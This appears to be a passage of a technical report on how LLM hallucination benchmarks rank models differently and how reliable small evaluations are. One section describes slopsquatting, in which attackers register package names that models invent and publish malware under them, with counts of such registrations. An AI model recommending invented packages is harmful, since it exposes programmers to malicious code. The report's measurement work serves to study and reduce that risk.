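The shortage is worse for cautious models. GPT-5 mini and nano hallucinated on only 3–4% of Li's hardest questions, or about seven of the 200 in that tier. A wrong answer counts only if GPT-5 also got that question wrong. The test is therefore least informative for the lightweight variants that differ most from their flagships.

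For mixture-of-experts models, the way a model distributes text among its experts may be a better clue to whether it was distilled. These patterns persist through distillation, and Li cites a method that used them to detect it with over 94% accuracy.

### Storing parameters with fewer bits

The effects of compression are easier to isolate, because a tester can compare the compressed copy directly with the original. The most common method is quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Developers often start with 16 bits per parameter and reduce this to 8 or 4. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so a program rounds each parameter to the nearest one:

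stored integer = round(parameter / scale)

restored parameter = stored integer × scale

With a scale of 0.1, the program stores 0.34 as 3 and restores it as 0.3. Using 8 bits gives 256 possible values over the same range, so the rounding errors are about one sixteenth as large.

Allen-Zhu and Li also quantised the models in their biography experiment. At 8 bits, the models kept their full capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit model can have twice as many parameters in the same memory, but it would still hold only about 70% as much knowledge as the 8-bit model.

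The biography models held as many facts as they could store. Most commercial models don't, so they may lose less knowledge when quantised to 4 bits. The biography models also had no way to abstain, so the experiment measured how quantisation affects knowledge but not how it affects guessing.

Quantisation's effect on wrong answers depends on how much accuracy the model loses and how often it abstains on the questions it can no longer answer correctly. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 40% and a hallucination rate of 50%, so that it answers half of the remaining 60% wrongly, or 30% of all questions. If quantisation lowers its accuracy by 3 points and it abstains on half of the newly lost questions, wrong answers rise to 31.5% of all questions. If it guesses wrongly on all of them, wrong answers rise to 33%. Accuracy is 37% in both cases, so a tester has to count abstentions before and after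 quantisation to tell them apart.

Some flagship models are themselves quantised. Moonshot trained its flagship, Kimi K2 Thinking, to work with 4-bit parameters from the start. According to a post quoted by Willison, a copy ran on two desktop computers with "no loss in quality". A trillion parameters would take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits, but this copy took up 658. The claim of no loss compares the copy with the model Moonshot released, which already used 4 bits, so it doesn't show how a 16-bit version would have performed.

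Users may also get a compressed model without knowing it. Li cites a study by Gao and colleagues (2025) in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave output that differed from that of Meta's original parameters. Quantisation is one possible reason. In other work Li cites, statistical tests on a model's text failed to detect quantisation about half the time. Two testers who use different services could therefore get different hallucination rates for nominally the same open model.

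### Removing parameters

Pruning often removes whole sections of the network. The developer then retrains the remaining model to recover some of what it lost. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make the two small Llama 3.2 models, so Li's results give a before-and-after comparison.

| | Accuracy, all tiers | Hallucination rate, fifth tier | Deniz and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 39% | 3% | 62.0 |
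| Llama 3.2 3B, pruned | 32% | 3% | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, pruned | 24% | 6% | 46.9 |

The pruned models lost 7 and 15 points of accuracy but hardly guessed more on the obscure fifth-tier facts. All three accuracies are within about two points of what Li's line predicts for models of their size, so starting from a larger model gave the small ones no visible advantage in factual recall.

In Deniz and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter model even had a higher average score than the original. That average gives much of its weight to tasks that need little stored knowledge, so the higher score is compatible with the loss of facts in Li's test.

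However, Meta also used soft-label distillation and new post-training, so the table shows the combined effect of these changes and pruning. Pruning alone may have made the model more likely to guess, and either distillation or post-training could have hidden this. To separate the effects, Meta would have to test the model right after pruning and again after each later stage of training.

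## Why do different tests rank the same models differently?

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in November 2025. But on a different test, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), its rate was 79.5%, the third-highest of 17 model set-ups. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had lower rates on that test, even though they guess from memory far more than Haiku does.

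| | AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience, wrong share of attempts | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% | 58% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking on | 81% | 56% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 43% | 61.9% |

The middle column, calculated from the accuracies and rates given earlier, explains much of the reversal. Every abstention lowers the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. HalluHard mostly divides hallucinated claims by the claims a model made, so abstentions aren't counted. When the AA-Omniscience results use a similar denominator, Haiku's lead disappears. Haiku answers fewer questions than GPT-5, but it also gets fewer right, and its answers are wrong about as often.

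The same conversion gives a higher error rate for GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that a blogger praised for its 28% hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) confirms that rate, at 28.1%, and reports an accuracy of 25.1%. These figures imply that GLM-5.2 got 21% of the questions wrong, so about 46% of its clearly right or wrong answers were wrong.

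### Checking claims against their sources

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A typical question is how survival analysis handles incomplete observations. The model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims. After each of its first two replies, a second language model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so the tested model gives three replies in all.

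A judge built on GPT-5 mini marks replies on the first three subjects. It picks out claims that come with a reference, searches the web, opens the cited work where it can (including PDFs), and checks whether the work exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists but doesn't support the claim, because its designers wanted answers that don't change over time.

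HalluHard's standard is much stricter than a short answer key. A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination on HalluHard but would be correct on AA-Omniscience. That probably explains why even the best set-up without web search, GPT-5.2 with thinking on, had a hallucination rate of 53.8% on HalluHard.

Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge marks each one as a whole. A reply fails if it contains even one invented package, function or argument, such as "read_jsonl", a function the pandas library doesn't have. HalluHard's headline figure averages the percentage of programming replies that fail with the percentages of claims that are hallucinated in the other subjects.

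Mistakes can also build up over a conversation, which single-question tests can't detect. In the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose from one reply to the next, and 3–20% of the wrong references in first replies appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions got narrower.

### From memory to a supplied document

How a model behaves when it answers from memory poorly predicts how it behaves when it works from a document. Gemma and Llama are the most striking example. On the fifth tier of Li's obscure-facts test, Gemma 3 guessed at nearly everything, while Llama guessed at almost nothing. The August 2025 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* tested the same models on summarising short news articles.

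| | Li's fifth tier, from memory | Vectara, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 98% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 5.0% |

Gemma did better than the nearest Llama at every size. Knowledge matters much less on Vectara's list than on SimpleQA. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were 30 points apart in their share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, but their hallucination rates on Vectara's list were 1.5% and 1.7%.

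Some newer models show the same split. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested whether models would make up figures when asked for ones that a long document didn't contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. On AA-Omniscience, according to arrowtsx.dev, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and Opus 4.8 had one of 36%. So when GPT-5.5 didn't answer a question about the world correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining, but it almost never made up a figure missing from a document. OpenAI's o3 is similar. It gave wrong answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, or 80% of those it didn't get right. But on the hardest questions in *HalluWorld*, which are about material in the prompt, it had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5%.

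Cheng and colleagues test four abilities separately and combine the results into one score: recalling facts, using a search tool, keeping to a document and answering questions about images. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would do better to look only at the document results.

### What happened when Vectara changed its documents

Rankings can change when the documents change, even if the task stays the same. Vectara's old list used 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and based its rates on the 831 that every model summarised. By 2025 the leading models had similar scores near the top of the list. Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as a passage from a processor manual on how the pins set the boot mode.

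The hallucination rate of Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose only from 2.9% to 3.3% on the new documents, and the model moved to the top of the list. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 had lower rates than Flash-Lite on the old documents, at 2.4% and 1.4%, but both had rates above 10% on the new ones, as did Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

The new documents are probably the main reason, since Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer and more complex articles. But under the new instructions, models also had to keep summaries under a fifth of the original length, and could reply with a set sentence if they couldn't summarise the text. Vectara reports separately how often each model gave a summary.

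A model's settings can also change its rank. On the old documents, GPT-5's hallucination rate was 1.4% with high reasoning effort and 4.9% with minimal effort, so changing that setting alone moved it from ahead of Flash-Lite to behind it.

### Long answers and web search

The subject of a long answer can affect the hallucination rate more than the choice of model does. OpenAI tested seven of its models without web access on three sets of prompts that call for long answers. On questions about general concepts, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9%. On FActScore's biography prompts, they ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. A vendor that quoted only the results for general concepts could describe any of the seven as fairly reliable.

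Models with web search need much less of the recall that closed-book tests measure. Fan and colleagues note that a search version of GPT-4o scored 90% on SimpleQA, while GPT-4o scored 38% from memory. GPT-5 with thinking and search reached 95.1%. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so scores this high leave hardly any room to rank models.

Models that can search still get different scores on HalluHard, but their ranking changes. Without search, GPT-5.2 with thinking on had a lower hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5, at 53.8% against 60.0%. With search, Opus had the lower rate, at 30.2% against 38.2%. The results for research papers suggest why the order changed. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed each check.

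| | Cited work not found or wrong | Cited work doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search helped both models find real works to cite, but GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, while Claude relied on encyclopedias. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a link, so GPT-5.2 often described papers it hadn't read. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference between the models. If so, the ranking with search partly reflects which file types each vendor's search tool could open in early 2026, and a software update could reverse it.

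Search didn't reduce hallucination rates everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and so did Opus 4.5's on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

### Whether the prompt leaves room to abstain

The AA-Omniscience prompt invites models to abstain. HalluHard's instructions ask for a citation with every factual claim, so a model without a source may invent one. Kalai and colleagues' experiment with stated penalties showed that instructions change how often models guess. A model that responds strongly to an invitation to abstain will therefore look much better on AA-Omniscience than on a test without one.

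The form of the question has an effect too. Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure but real things, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries, and some about things that don't exist. The models abstained much more often on these short questions than they did in long answers.

The models were also more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item appears in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess, but not often enough for the model to get it right. If that is correct, models that often guess wrongly about obscure real items will look better than they should on a test built on invented ones. The same model may therefore score quite differently for caution on PhantomBench and Li's test.

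With thinking on, GPT-5.2 abstained much more on the short questions, while DeepSeek's models abstained less. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, though it was lower at low effort (28.8%) than at medium (33.5%). Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. The two models would therefore rank about equally in a test with GPT-5.2's reasoning off, but GPT-5.2 would rank far ahead with its reasoning set to high.

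### Counting invented software packages

Programmers install most of their software from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes output instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. Anyone can then register that package's name and publish malicious code under it, an attack known as slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five models do this. It reused 39,969 programming questions from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues. About half came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. Churilov put each question to each model once in April 2026 and got 199,840 responses, with five missing.

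A program extracted the package names from install commands and import statements, and Churilov checked the doubtful ones against the live registries in November. Each name went through two separate checks, which were repeated at least 12 hours later. A name counted as invented only if the package didn't exist when the model named it. The result is unusually reliable because the registries show whether a package exists, so no language model has to judge.

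Churilov reports the share of package mentions that were invented and the share of responses with at least one invented package. The last column below is calculated from the others by leaving out refusals, which here include replies with no usable code.

| | Per mention | Per response | Refused | Per response, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
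| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per package mention but the lowest per response, because it refused almost a third of the questions and a refusal can't contain an invented package. When refusals are excluded, it drops to third per response. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly ever refused, but it also looks better per response because it named fewer packages and so had fewer chances to invent one. By Churilov's counts, it named about two packages for every three answers, while Sonnet 4.6 named slightly more than one per answer.

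Which rate to use depends on the purpose. A security team deciding whether to trust a package name should use the rate per mention. Someone who wants to know how often the model will give them a bad install command during a day's work needs the rate per response, and should also account for how many questions the model leaves unanswered.

The differences are small, and the three highest rates per mention are not statistically distinguishable. In the 2024 study, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in this comparison, now has a rate similar to those of Gemini and GPT.

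The gap remains on HalluHard's programming questions, though. DeepSeek V3.2 failed on 67.8% of replies, compared with 31.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.8% for GPT-5.2. HalluHard also covers less common languages, such as Scala and Elixir, and counts invented functions and arguments, which were more common than invented packages. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because package names appear all over the web, while details of what a function accepts are mostly found in its full documentation. Models from different vendors may now perform similarly on common facts but still differ on rare ones.

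Haiku 4.5 had a lower hallucination rate than the larger Sonnet 4.6 on both of Churilov's measures, but it did worst of the three Claude 4.5 models on HalluHard. Churilov first attributed Haiku's result partly to extended thinking, then found that neither model had used it. The only explanation Churilov now offers is a possible difference in post-training.

The five models had 104 invented names in common. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, somebody had registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, but names on it were no more likely to be registered than the others. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

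### Where the questions come from

Churilov's results also depend on where the questions came from. On both sets from Stack Overflow, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest hallucination rate per mention of the five models, at 1.5% and 1.8%. On the two sets written by a language model, it tied for the highest rate on one, at 5.4%, and had the highest on the other, at 6.3%. Its many refusals may partly explain this, because the questions it did answer may not be typical.

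The ranking also depends on the programming language. Haiku had the lowest rate for Python, at 4.4%, and Sonnet 4.6 the lowest for JavaScript, at 1.7%. All five models did worse in Python, although the 2024 models had done worse in JavaScript.

Many test designers use a model to choose hard questions, which can bias the results for or against that model. When building SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. This lowers the scores of GPT-4, and probably of models trained on similar data, more than those of models with different gaps in their knowledge. Li's test instead favours Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models whose answers decided each question's tier.

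*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tests models on 827 questions in Arabic. Alansari and Luqman started with 1,500 questions, many of them on myths, superstitions and rare facts. They removed unclear ones, tried the rest on several models, and kept those most likely to cause hallucinations. They then added questions they hadn't tried on any model, to limit the bias from this selection. Hallucination rates on this set are high by design, so they don't measure how often a model hallucinates in Arabic generally. Comparing them directly with rates on an English test wouldn't isolate the effect of language either, because the subjects and the way questions were selected also differ.

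The order of the models changes from task to task even within the hard part of *HalluWorld*, the 12 tasks on which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on had a rate of 8.8% on one of these tasks, where o3 had 26.2%, and 31.2% on another, where o3 had 18.8%. On average, o3's rate was 2.4 points lower, but a slightly different choice of tasks could have reversed the order.

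Using different questions of the same kind affects the results much less. Artificial Analysis keeps some AA-Omniscience questions private and compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This also suggests that vendors haven't gained much by training on the public questions.

### Who marks the answers

To check HalluHard's judge, two postgraduate students marked more than 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. They agreed with each other on whether the cited work supported the claim in 92.5% of cases. The judge's verdicts matched their joint verdicts on 87.9% of claims. SAFE, an older automatic checker that uses only the snippets from a web search, matched them on 81.8%.

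A judge that is wrong about one claim in eight can still rank models correctly. If it makes errors at the same rate *e* on true and false claims from every model, then:

measured rate = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × true rate

If *e* is 12%, models with true rates of 60% and 80% would have measured rates of 57.6% and 72.8%. The gap shrinks by about a quarter, but the order stays the same. The order could change only if the judge grades some models more harshly or leniently than others, for example because it gives higher scores to the style of its own family.

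GPT-5 mini, the judge on HalluHard, doesn't seem to have graded its own replies much too leniently, since its rate of 75.9% was the sixth-worst of the 17. Its grading might still have been biased towards GPT-5.2, and it also wrote the questions on research papers and medicine. Having judges from several vendors grade the same replies would show whether each one ranks its own family higher. Artificial Analysis uses a Google model as its grader, and Google's models now have the lowest rates on its test, but checking a short answer against a known key leaves much less room for bias.

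Vectara introduced another grader, FaithJudge, because of the limits of existing hallucination detectors, including its own. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge as a language model that marks replies after seeing examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. It grades summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data.

On the old list, GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 7.7%. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives 15.9% for GPT-4o and 9.8% for the same version of R1. For the 12 models on the poster, the rank correlation with the old list is only about 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is used for the match. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement must come from the added tasks, and the poster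 shows only selected models.

Correcting a scoring method doesn't always change the ranking. Churilov first checked package names against lists from 2025 and counted some correct import statements as hallucinations, because a Python module can have a different name from its package. Fixing this and some smaller faults lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth, from a range of 4.6–6.1% to 3.6–5.0%. The five models stayed in the same order because the faults had affected them all about equally.

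### Which differences carry over

Larger models in a family do better than smaller ones fairly consistently across tests that give no credit for abstaining. On HalluHard, hallucination rates were 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5 without thinking. They were 79.5% for Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5, and 69.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Larger models are usually also more accurate on closed-book tests. The main exception is that Haiku invented packages at a lower rate than Sonnet, but the difference was less than half a percentage point.

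Some models that abstain readily on one closed-book test also do so on another. Anthropic's 2025 models did on both AA-Omniscience and Li's test of obscure facts, and GPT-5 mini did on both SimpleQA and Li's test. This caution didn't carry over to long answers with citations, where GPT-5 mini and Haiku both did badly. Five models have a published rate on both AA-Omniscience and HalluHard: the three in the first table, plus Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GLM-4.7. The rank correlation between the two tests is −0.4 or −0.7, depending on which of two published figures for Gemini 3 Pro one uses. Five models are too few to establish that the tests tend to rank models in opposite orders, but they show that a low rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't guarantee a low rate on HalluHard.

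The ranking of vendors carries over least from one test to another. In the comparisons above, it changed with the task, the documents, access to search and the reasoning setting, sometimes even for the same models. A claim that one vendor's models hallucinate less than another's therefore needs to include the name of the test, the settings and the fraction reported.

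## How far can a comparison on a few topics be trusted?

Many comparisons of models rest on a few dozen questions. In *AI Hallucination* (2025), Dilmegani tested 37 models on 60 questions about CNN articles and found that even the latest ones had hallucination rates above 15%. On a test of that size, a model with 9 wrong answers has an error rate of 15%, and one with 15 has a rate of 25%. Two equally reliable models could easily differ by those ten points by chance.

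### What 60 questions can tell apart

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions a tester could have asked. Another 60 would give a somewhat different score, even if the model stayed the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that testers report the standard error, which estimates the typical size of this variation. For an error share *p* on *n* questions:

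standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*]

This gives 4.6 percentage points for the first model and 5.6 for the second. The standard error of the difference between the models is √(4.6² + 5.6²) = 7.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval is 10 ± 14 points, or roughly −4 to +24. If testers repeated the comparison many times with new questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the models may be equally good, but it also includes differences as large as 20 points, so the result is not evidence that they are equal.

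That calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated. If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise, because a hard question tends to hurt both. With *r* as the correlation between the two models' results, question by question:

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose both models got the same seven questions wrong. The first model then got two wrong that the second didn't, and the second got eight wrong that the first didn't. The correlation is about 0.5, the standard error falls to 5.1 points, and the interval narrows to about 0 to 20 points. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require the results for each question, and many leaderboards publish only totals.

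The paired result seems to be on the edge of statistical significance, but a direct count gives weaker evidence of a difference. The models differed on only ten questions, which split eight to two. A fair coin tossed ten times would give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time, well above the usual 5% cutoff.

The formula understates the uncertainty here because it assumes that a test's average score follows a bell curve across samples. The central limit theorem guarantees this only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

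The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero even though 60 questions can't prove that the model never errs. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For 60 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 6% if the model makes no errors, and from 8% to 26% if it makes 9.

### Ten questions on one topic

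A small test often has several questions on each of a few topics, and a model trained on a lot of text about maritime law will probably get most of the maritime law questions right. Its results on those questions are therefore not fully separate pieces of evidence, as this report has treated them so far. The intra-topic correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike a model's results are within a topic. It is 0 when one result on a topic doesn't help predict another, and 1 when a model gets either all the questions on a topic right or all of them wrong. If *ρ* is 1, ten questions on a topic provide no more evidence than one.

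The design effect is the factor by which this grouping increases the variance of the score. With *m* questions per topic:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If *ρ* is 0.2 and the test has six topics of ten questions, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 60 questions then give only as much information as 60 / 2.8, or about 21, independent questions. The unpaired interval for the difference between the two models widens to about −14 to +34 points.

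The same 60 questions would be worth more if they covered more topics:

| Topics | Questions per topic | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.2 | 50 |
| 12 | 5 | 1.8 | 33 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 1 | 60 | 12.8 | 5 |

Adding questions on the same six topics helps little. Doubling the test to 120 questions raises the equivalent number of independent questions from 21 to 25, and no number of extra questions can raise it above 30.

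The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template, but about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. In Miller's data from Anthropic models, allowing for groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage, but increased it by only 10% on another.

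In Qiu's repeated random draws of 100 maths problems, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all of them came from ten templates. The ordinary intervals, which ignore the grouping, were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the model's score on the full pool of problems only 51% of the time.

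Statistical corrections can't fully fix this when a test has too few groups. One standard method resamples whole groups from the test itself. With 40 programming tasks from two projects, its 95% intervals contained the right score only 53% of the time. With 40 tasks from a single project, they never did, because one project provides no information about how projects differ. Qiu got that information from other systems' published results on the same tasks, and results from three systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

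None of this applies to a reader who cares only about the six topics tested. For example, a hospital that will use a model only for questions on those topics doesn't need to generalise the results to other topics.

Small tests can also work well as substitutes for a particular large one. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, from 100 carefully chosen questions, with an average error below 2 points. One way to choose the questions is to find those whose results predict the results on many others. But the estimate can be inaccurate for a model specialised in one field, because its pattern of right and wrong answers may be unusual. It also doesn't cover subjects that MMLU leaves out.

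### How many questions are enough?

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Testers usually aim for 80%. With a 5% significance level, the number of independent questions each model needs is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing error shares of 15% and 20% takes about 900 questions (7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025). If both models answered the same questions and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, half as many would be enough. If the questions were instead grouped into topics of ten, with a correlation within topics (*ρ*) of 0.2, the original 900 would rise to about 2,500. A test of 60 independent questions has only a 28% chance of detecting even a larger gap, between 15% and 25%.

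Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. That number should be about 730, since the example's assumptions imply that pairing halves the variance, while Miller reduces it by only a third. The error barely weakens the advice, because the example also assumes that a model's answers involve no randomness. Few tests meet that assumption, and randomness raises the number of questions needed.

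### Each model has its own denominator

The hallucination rate is harder to estimate than the error share because it leaves out every question the model got right, so the more accurate a model is, the fewer questions remain to calculate its rate from. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly on the revised AA-Omniscience. On a 60-question test, a model with that accuracy would have about 19 questions left. If it answered 10 of those wrongly, its hallucination rate would be 53%, with a Wilson interval from 32% to 73%.

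Those 19 questions also differ from the ones a weaker model misses. Suppose a test has 20 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard questions. The stronger model knows all the easy and medium answers, and the weaker one knows only the easy ones. When they don't know an answer, both models guess wrongly at the same rates: 80% on medium questions, where the subject looks familiar, and 40% on hard ones, where it doesn't.

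- Stronger model: 8 wrong out of 20 misses, a hallucination rate of 40%
- Weaker model: 16 + 8 = 24 wrong out of 40 misses, a hallucination rate of 60%

The 20-point gap comes entirely from which questions each model missed. If models guessed more often on hard questions than on medium ones, the stronger model would have the higher rate instead. A tester can check for this by comparing the two models only on questions that both missed. In this example, both would score 40%. A real test of 60 questions would usually leave too few shared misses for a useful comparison.

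Faulty questions add to the problem. If two of the 60 questions have a wrong answer key, a good model will usually be marked wrong on both. Those two would make up about a tenth of its 19 misses, but only about a twentieth of the misses of a model with 30% accuracy.

The simple standard error doesn't fully apply to the hallucination rate either, because a new sample of questions would change both the number of wrong answers and the number of misses. Bowyer and colleagues describe a Bayesian method for such scores that starts from the counts of each possible outcome. It should work here too if the tester publishes those counts.

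### Comparing 29 models at once

A leaderboard of 29 models contains 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs. If all 29 were equally reliable and a reader tested every pair at the 5% level, about 20 pairs would appear to differ. Readers rarely test every pair, but they look first at the top and bottom of the list, where luck has the largest effect. If every model had a true error rate of 20% and their errors were independent, the best of the 29 would typically score about 10% on a 60-question test and the worst about 30%.

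The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% cutoff by the number of comparisons. For 406 pairs, the cutoff becomes 0.012%, and two models with error rates around 20% would have to differ by about 28 points on 60 unpaired questions to pass it. Churilov used a slightly less strict version in the package study, where nearly 40,000 questions per model were enough to tell the models apart in seven of the ten pairs. A reader who chose one pair before seeing any results, such as two models a company might buy, doesn't need the correction.

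### One biography

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus tested models on only one topic, his own biography. He gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in its reply. The text gives the number of models as 29, though the full results list 33. Thirteen models made no false statements, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Grok 4 made nine, including invented awards, and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

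One advantage of the method is that Monperrus knows where he did his postdoctoral work, so he could catch plausible errors that an outside checker might miss. He is also fairly obscure, as most people are. The test proves that particular models invented particular details, such as a birth year of 1978 instead of 1981, and gives some idea of the kinds of detail they invent.

A test on one person's biography can't show how often a model would make errors about other people. It samples only one topic, however many claims the biography contains. If a model writes one biography without errors, the 95% Bayesian interval for the share of comparable biographies in which it would make at least one error runs from 1% to 84%, assuming all shares were equally likely beforehand.

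Counts of false statements are hard to compare even for this one subject. The longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, so it had many more chances to be wrong. Gemma 3 1B made two false statements, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro made four. Dividing each count by the number of claims in the reply would make such comparisons fairer. The model that said no widely known person had that name made no false statements, but it didn't give a biography either.

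Monperrus collected the replies between April 2025 and February 2026, apparently one per model. GPT-5 made no false statements, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. The models could have got worse and then recovered, but ordinary variation between replies would explain the results just as well. Monperrus set the models' randomness to zero where possible, which makes replies more repeatable but doesn't remove this uncertainty. Miller advises against using that setting because it changes the behaviour being tested. A model that is right 60% of the time under normal settings may become right every time, while one that is right 40% of the time may never be right.

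The test would be better if many researchers checked their own biographies, as Monperrus suggests. Automatic marking could do only part of this work. Given a list of known false statements, Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of the ones that appeared in the replies, with hardly any false alarms, but it could not find errors missing from the list.

### Twenty-two questions, asked every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, has more questions and many more repetitions. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For its first report, staff hand-marked repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", so the results cover much more than hallucination.

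The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

The strength of this design is daily repetition, because a tester who asked only once could have recorded a failure and missed the correct answers on other days. It is harder to establish why an answer changed. The cause could be ordinary randomness in the model's answers, an update by the vendor or, if the chatbot searches the web, different search results.

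Repetition can't make up for the small number of questions, though. Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions come to about 1,500 per chatbot, but they still cover only 22 questions. Miller separates the two sources of variation:

variance of the score = (variation between questions + randomness in answers / *K*) / *n*

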